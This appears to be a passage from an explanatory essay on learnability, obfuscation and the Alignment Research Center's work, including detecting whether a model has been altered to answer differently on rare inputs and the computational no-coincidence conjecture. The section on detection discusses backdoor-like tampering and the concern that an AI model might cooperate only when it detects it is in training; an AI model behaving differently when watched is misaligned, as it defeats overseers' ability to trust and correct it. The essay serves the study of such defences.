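The functions that are hardest to reconstruct are also impossible to learn efficiently. A short program with a secret key of, say, 128 bits can compute a pseudorandom function. Without the key, no efficient observer can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips, even by choosing the inputs. Suppose an efficient learner could study some examples and then predict 60 per cent of the remaining outputs. It would get about 600 of 1,000 new outputs right, compared with about 500 for coin flips, and could therefore distinguish the two. So no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing, whatever kind of model it produces.

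Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that even circuits with very few layers of gates are not efficiently PAC learnable if computing cube roots modulo a product of two large secret primes is hard. The random rules in Rao's theorem were unlearnable and had no short description, but a concept can be unlearnable even if a short program computes it. Pseudorandom functions, for example, are unlearnable, although a page of code can compute them.

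If a concept looks random to every efficient observer, efficient training will not produce an accurate model of it, so an efficiently trained, accurate model cannot be opaque for that reason. But a learner can still choose a key itself and output the resulting pseudorandom function, because the theorem only prevents it from matching a function whose key someone else chose. A learned model might therefore behave like a pseudorandom function on inputs where the training data don't constrain its output.

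A learnable function can also have unreadable code. PAC learning allows a learner to find an accurate, readable rule and then obfuscate it before output, which leaves the rule's error unchanged. Ordinary training has no obfuscation step, and it rewards accuracy rather than concealment. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce formal obfuscation, but find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in an informal sense. The effort researchers spend reverse engineering small networks supports the idea of informal obfuscation, but does not show that the task is comparable in difficulty to breaking a cipher.

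If an unreadable program computes a function from an efficiently learnable class, someone can run the program on many inputs and train a new model on the results. The new model does not depend on how the program was written. For conjunctions, the learner outputs a readable rule, but for neural networks the usual method outputs another network, which may be no easier to read.

### Detecting altered behaviour on a rare input

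Christiano and colleagues use relearning to check whether someone has tampered with a model. The defender receives a complete description of the model and one input, and must decide which of two cases holds. Either the model is the original and the input is random, or someone has altered the model so that it answers differently on this input and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.

The defender runs the model on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the results, and compares that function's answer on the suspect input with the model's. Altered inputs are so rare that most samples contain none, so the new function usually gives the original answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the VC dimension is 10 and ε is one in a million, 2,000 votes, each based on 200,000 inputs, give a wrong verdict less than once in 5,000 cases.

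In general, a defender with unlimited computing time can keep the chance of error to at most a constant times the VC dimension times ε, and no defender can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use it for each vote, so detection is efficient when ε is small enough.

Assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient detector can do noticeably better than random guessing on every Boolean circuit of polynomial size. A defender with unlimited time would almost never be wrong, because the VC dimension times ε is very small. If the circuits take a million bits to write down and have 100-bit inputs, the VC dimension is at most a million, so with ε at 2^(−100) the product is below 10^(−24).

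This is a precise example of a fully known program that is opaque on an input. The defender has all the code and knows the input, but cannot efficiently tell whether the program's output on it is part of the original behaviour. However, the theorem depends on a few specially constructed programs and does not apply to efficiently learnable classes.

Detection can also be much easier than learning. Suppose the model is a decision tree with at most 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A leaf at depth 20 receives only one input in 2^20, so fewer than 0.1 per cent of inputs reach depth 20 or more. If an alteration affects a randomly chosen input but fewer than one input in 2^40 overall, that input will almost always reach such a depth in the altered tree. The defender can therefore flag a suspect input if it reaches depth 20 or more, without running the tree on any other input. Christiano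 and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the model computes an answer instead of sampling its behaviour.

One motivation for such defences is the concern that an AI model might learn to cooperate only when it detects signs of being in training. Relearning is an unsatisfying defence, since a similar learning process would have produced the behaviour in the first place. The theory also assumes that the altered input is random, which training does not guarantee. However, developers can observe the whole training process. In the proof for general circuits, one piece of information from the program's construction would make detection easy, so training records might similarly help.

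### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Obfuscation hides the reason for a program's behaviour, but a reason still exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed more generally that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In 2025, *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a formal conjecture. Both this paper and the one on detection came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for explanations of neural networks' behaviour.

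The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has the surprising property if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have about one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them would do so, and the chance that none would is about 10^(−445). Some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end of an input into ones.

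The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program, called a verifier, that takes a circuit and a hint and then accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some polynomial-length hint makes the verifier accept, while for 99 per cent of random circuits no hint does. The hint acts as a reason for the surprising property, but it need not be a proof, because the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property.

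This tolerance for error makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP, which most theorists reject. The two would be equivalent if the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property. Every formula with no solution would then have a short proof that it has none. Almost no random circuit has the property by chance, so a verifier that is allowed mistakes on 1 per cent of random circuits can accept many more of them than have the property.

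Obfuscation does not refute the conjecture. If a circuit with the property is an obfuscated version of one with a clear structure, the hint can contain the original circuit, the reason it has the property, and the random numbers that the obfuscator used. The verifier can easily check this hint by repeating the obfuscation and comparing the result with the obfuscated circuit. Nobody who has only the obfuscated circuit can be expected to find the hint, but the conjecture concerns only whether it exists.

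Even if the computational no-coincidence conjecture is true, people may be unable to understand the explanations. ARC states that it does not seek explanations that people can understand, mainly because it thinks it unsafe to assume that people could understand the structures that matter for safety. It hopes instead to use its explanations in formally specified tasks, such as estimating the risk of rare failures. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, add that this would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models. But the failure of the formal conjecture would mean only that every verifier fails in some case. Circuits without a checkable reason could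 still be extraordinarily rare, and training might never produce one.

Dunbar and Aaronson looked for a version of the conjecture about neural networks. Such a version needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Using an approximation for wide networks, they showed that this near-independence requires the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input, to be nonlinear and to average zero when its input follows a standard normal distribution.

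For the activation z² − 1, which averages zero, each layer squares the correlation between the network's values on two inputs. A correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.81 after one layer and about 0.001 after six. For z², which averages 1, each layer turns a correlation k into (1 + 2k²)/3, so the correlation approaches 0.5 with depth instead of zero. ReLU, a common activation, makes different inputs more alike with depth unless one subtracts a constant to make its average zero. These results describe untrained networks with random weights, and Dunbar and Aaronson leave open whether the conjecture holds for these networks.

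### Where the conjecture stands

In its 2026 accounts, ARC reports neither a proof nor a refutation of the conjecture. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they could not rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. A 2025 post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, proves that, under an extra assumption, a weak version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. This makes the exact figure of 99 per cent less important, but does not show that any version is true.

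The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a more concrete goal, described in its *Competing with sampling*, of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, reports a method that estimates the average output of a network with random weights on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. The method does not account for the structure in trained networks, and the researcher concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying such structure and using it.

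The same researcher accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, because the weights could be obfuscated. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms, before obfuscation could hide it. Nobody has yet shown that this can be done for a large network.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says it is very likely that all computational phenomena, including the behaviour of large language models, have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. The argument for optimism is that mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand the patterns they found by hand, so an automatic search might explain what training finds. Finding explanations cannot be this easy for every program, because obfuscated programs are easy to produce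 but their structure is hard to recover.
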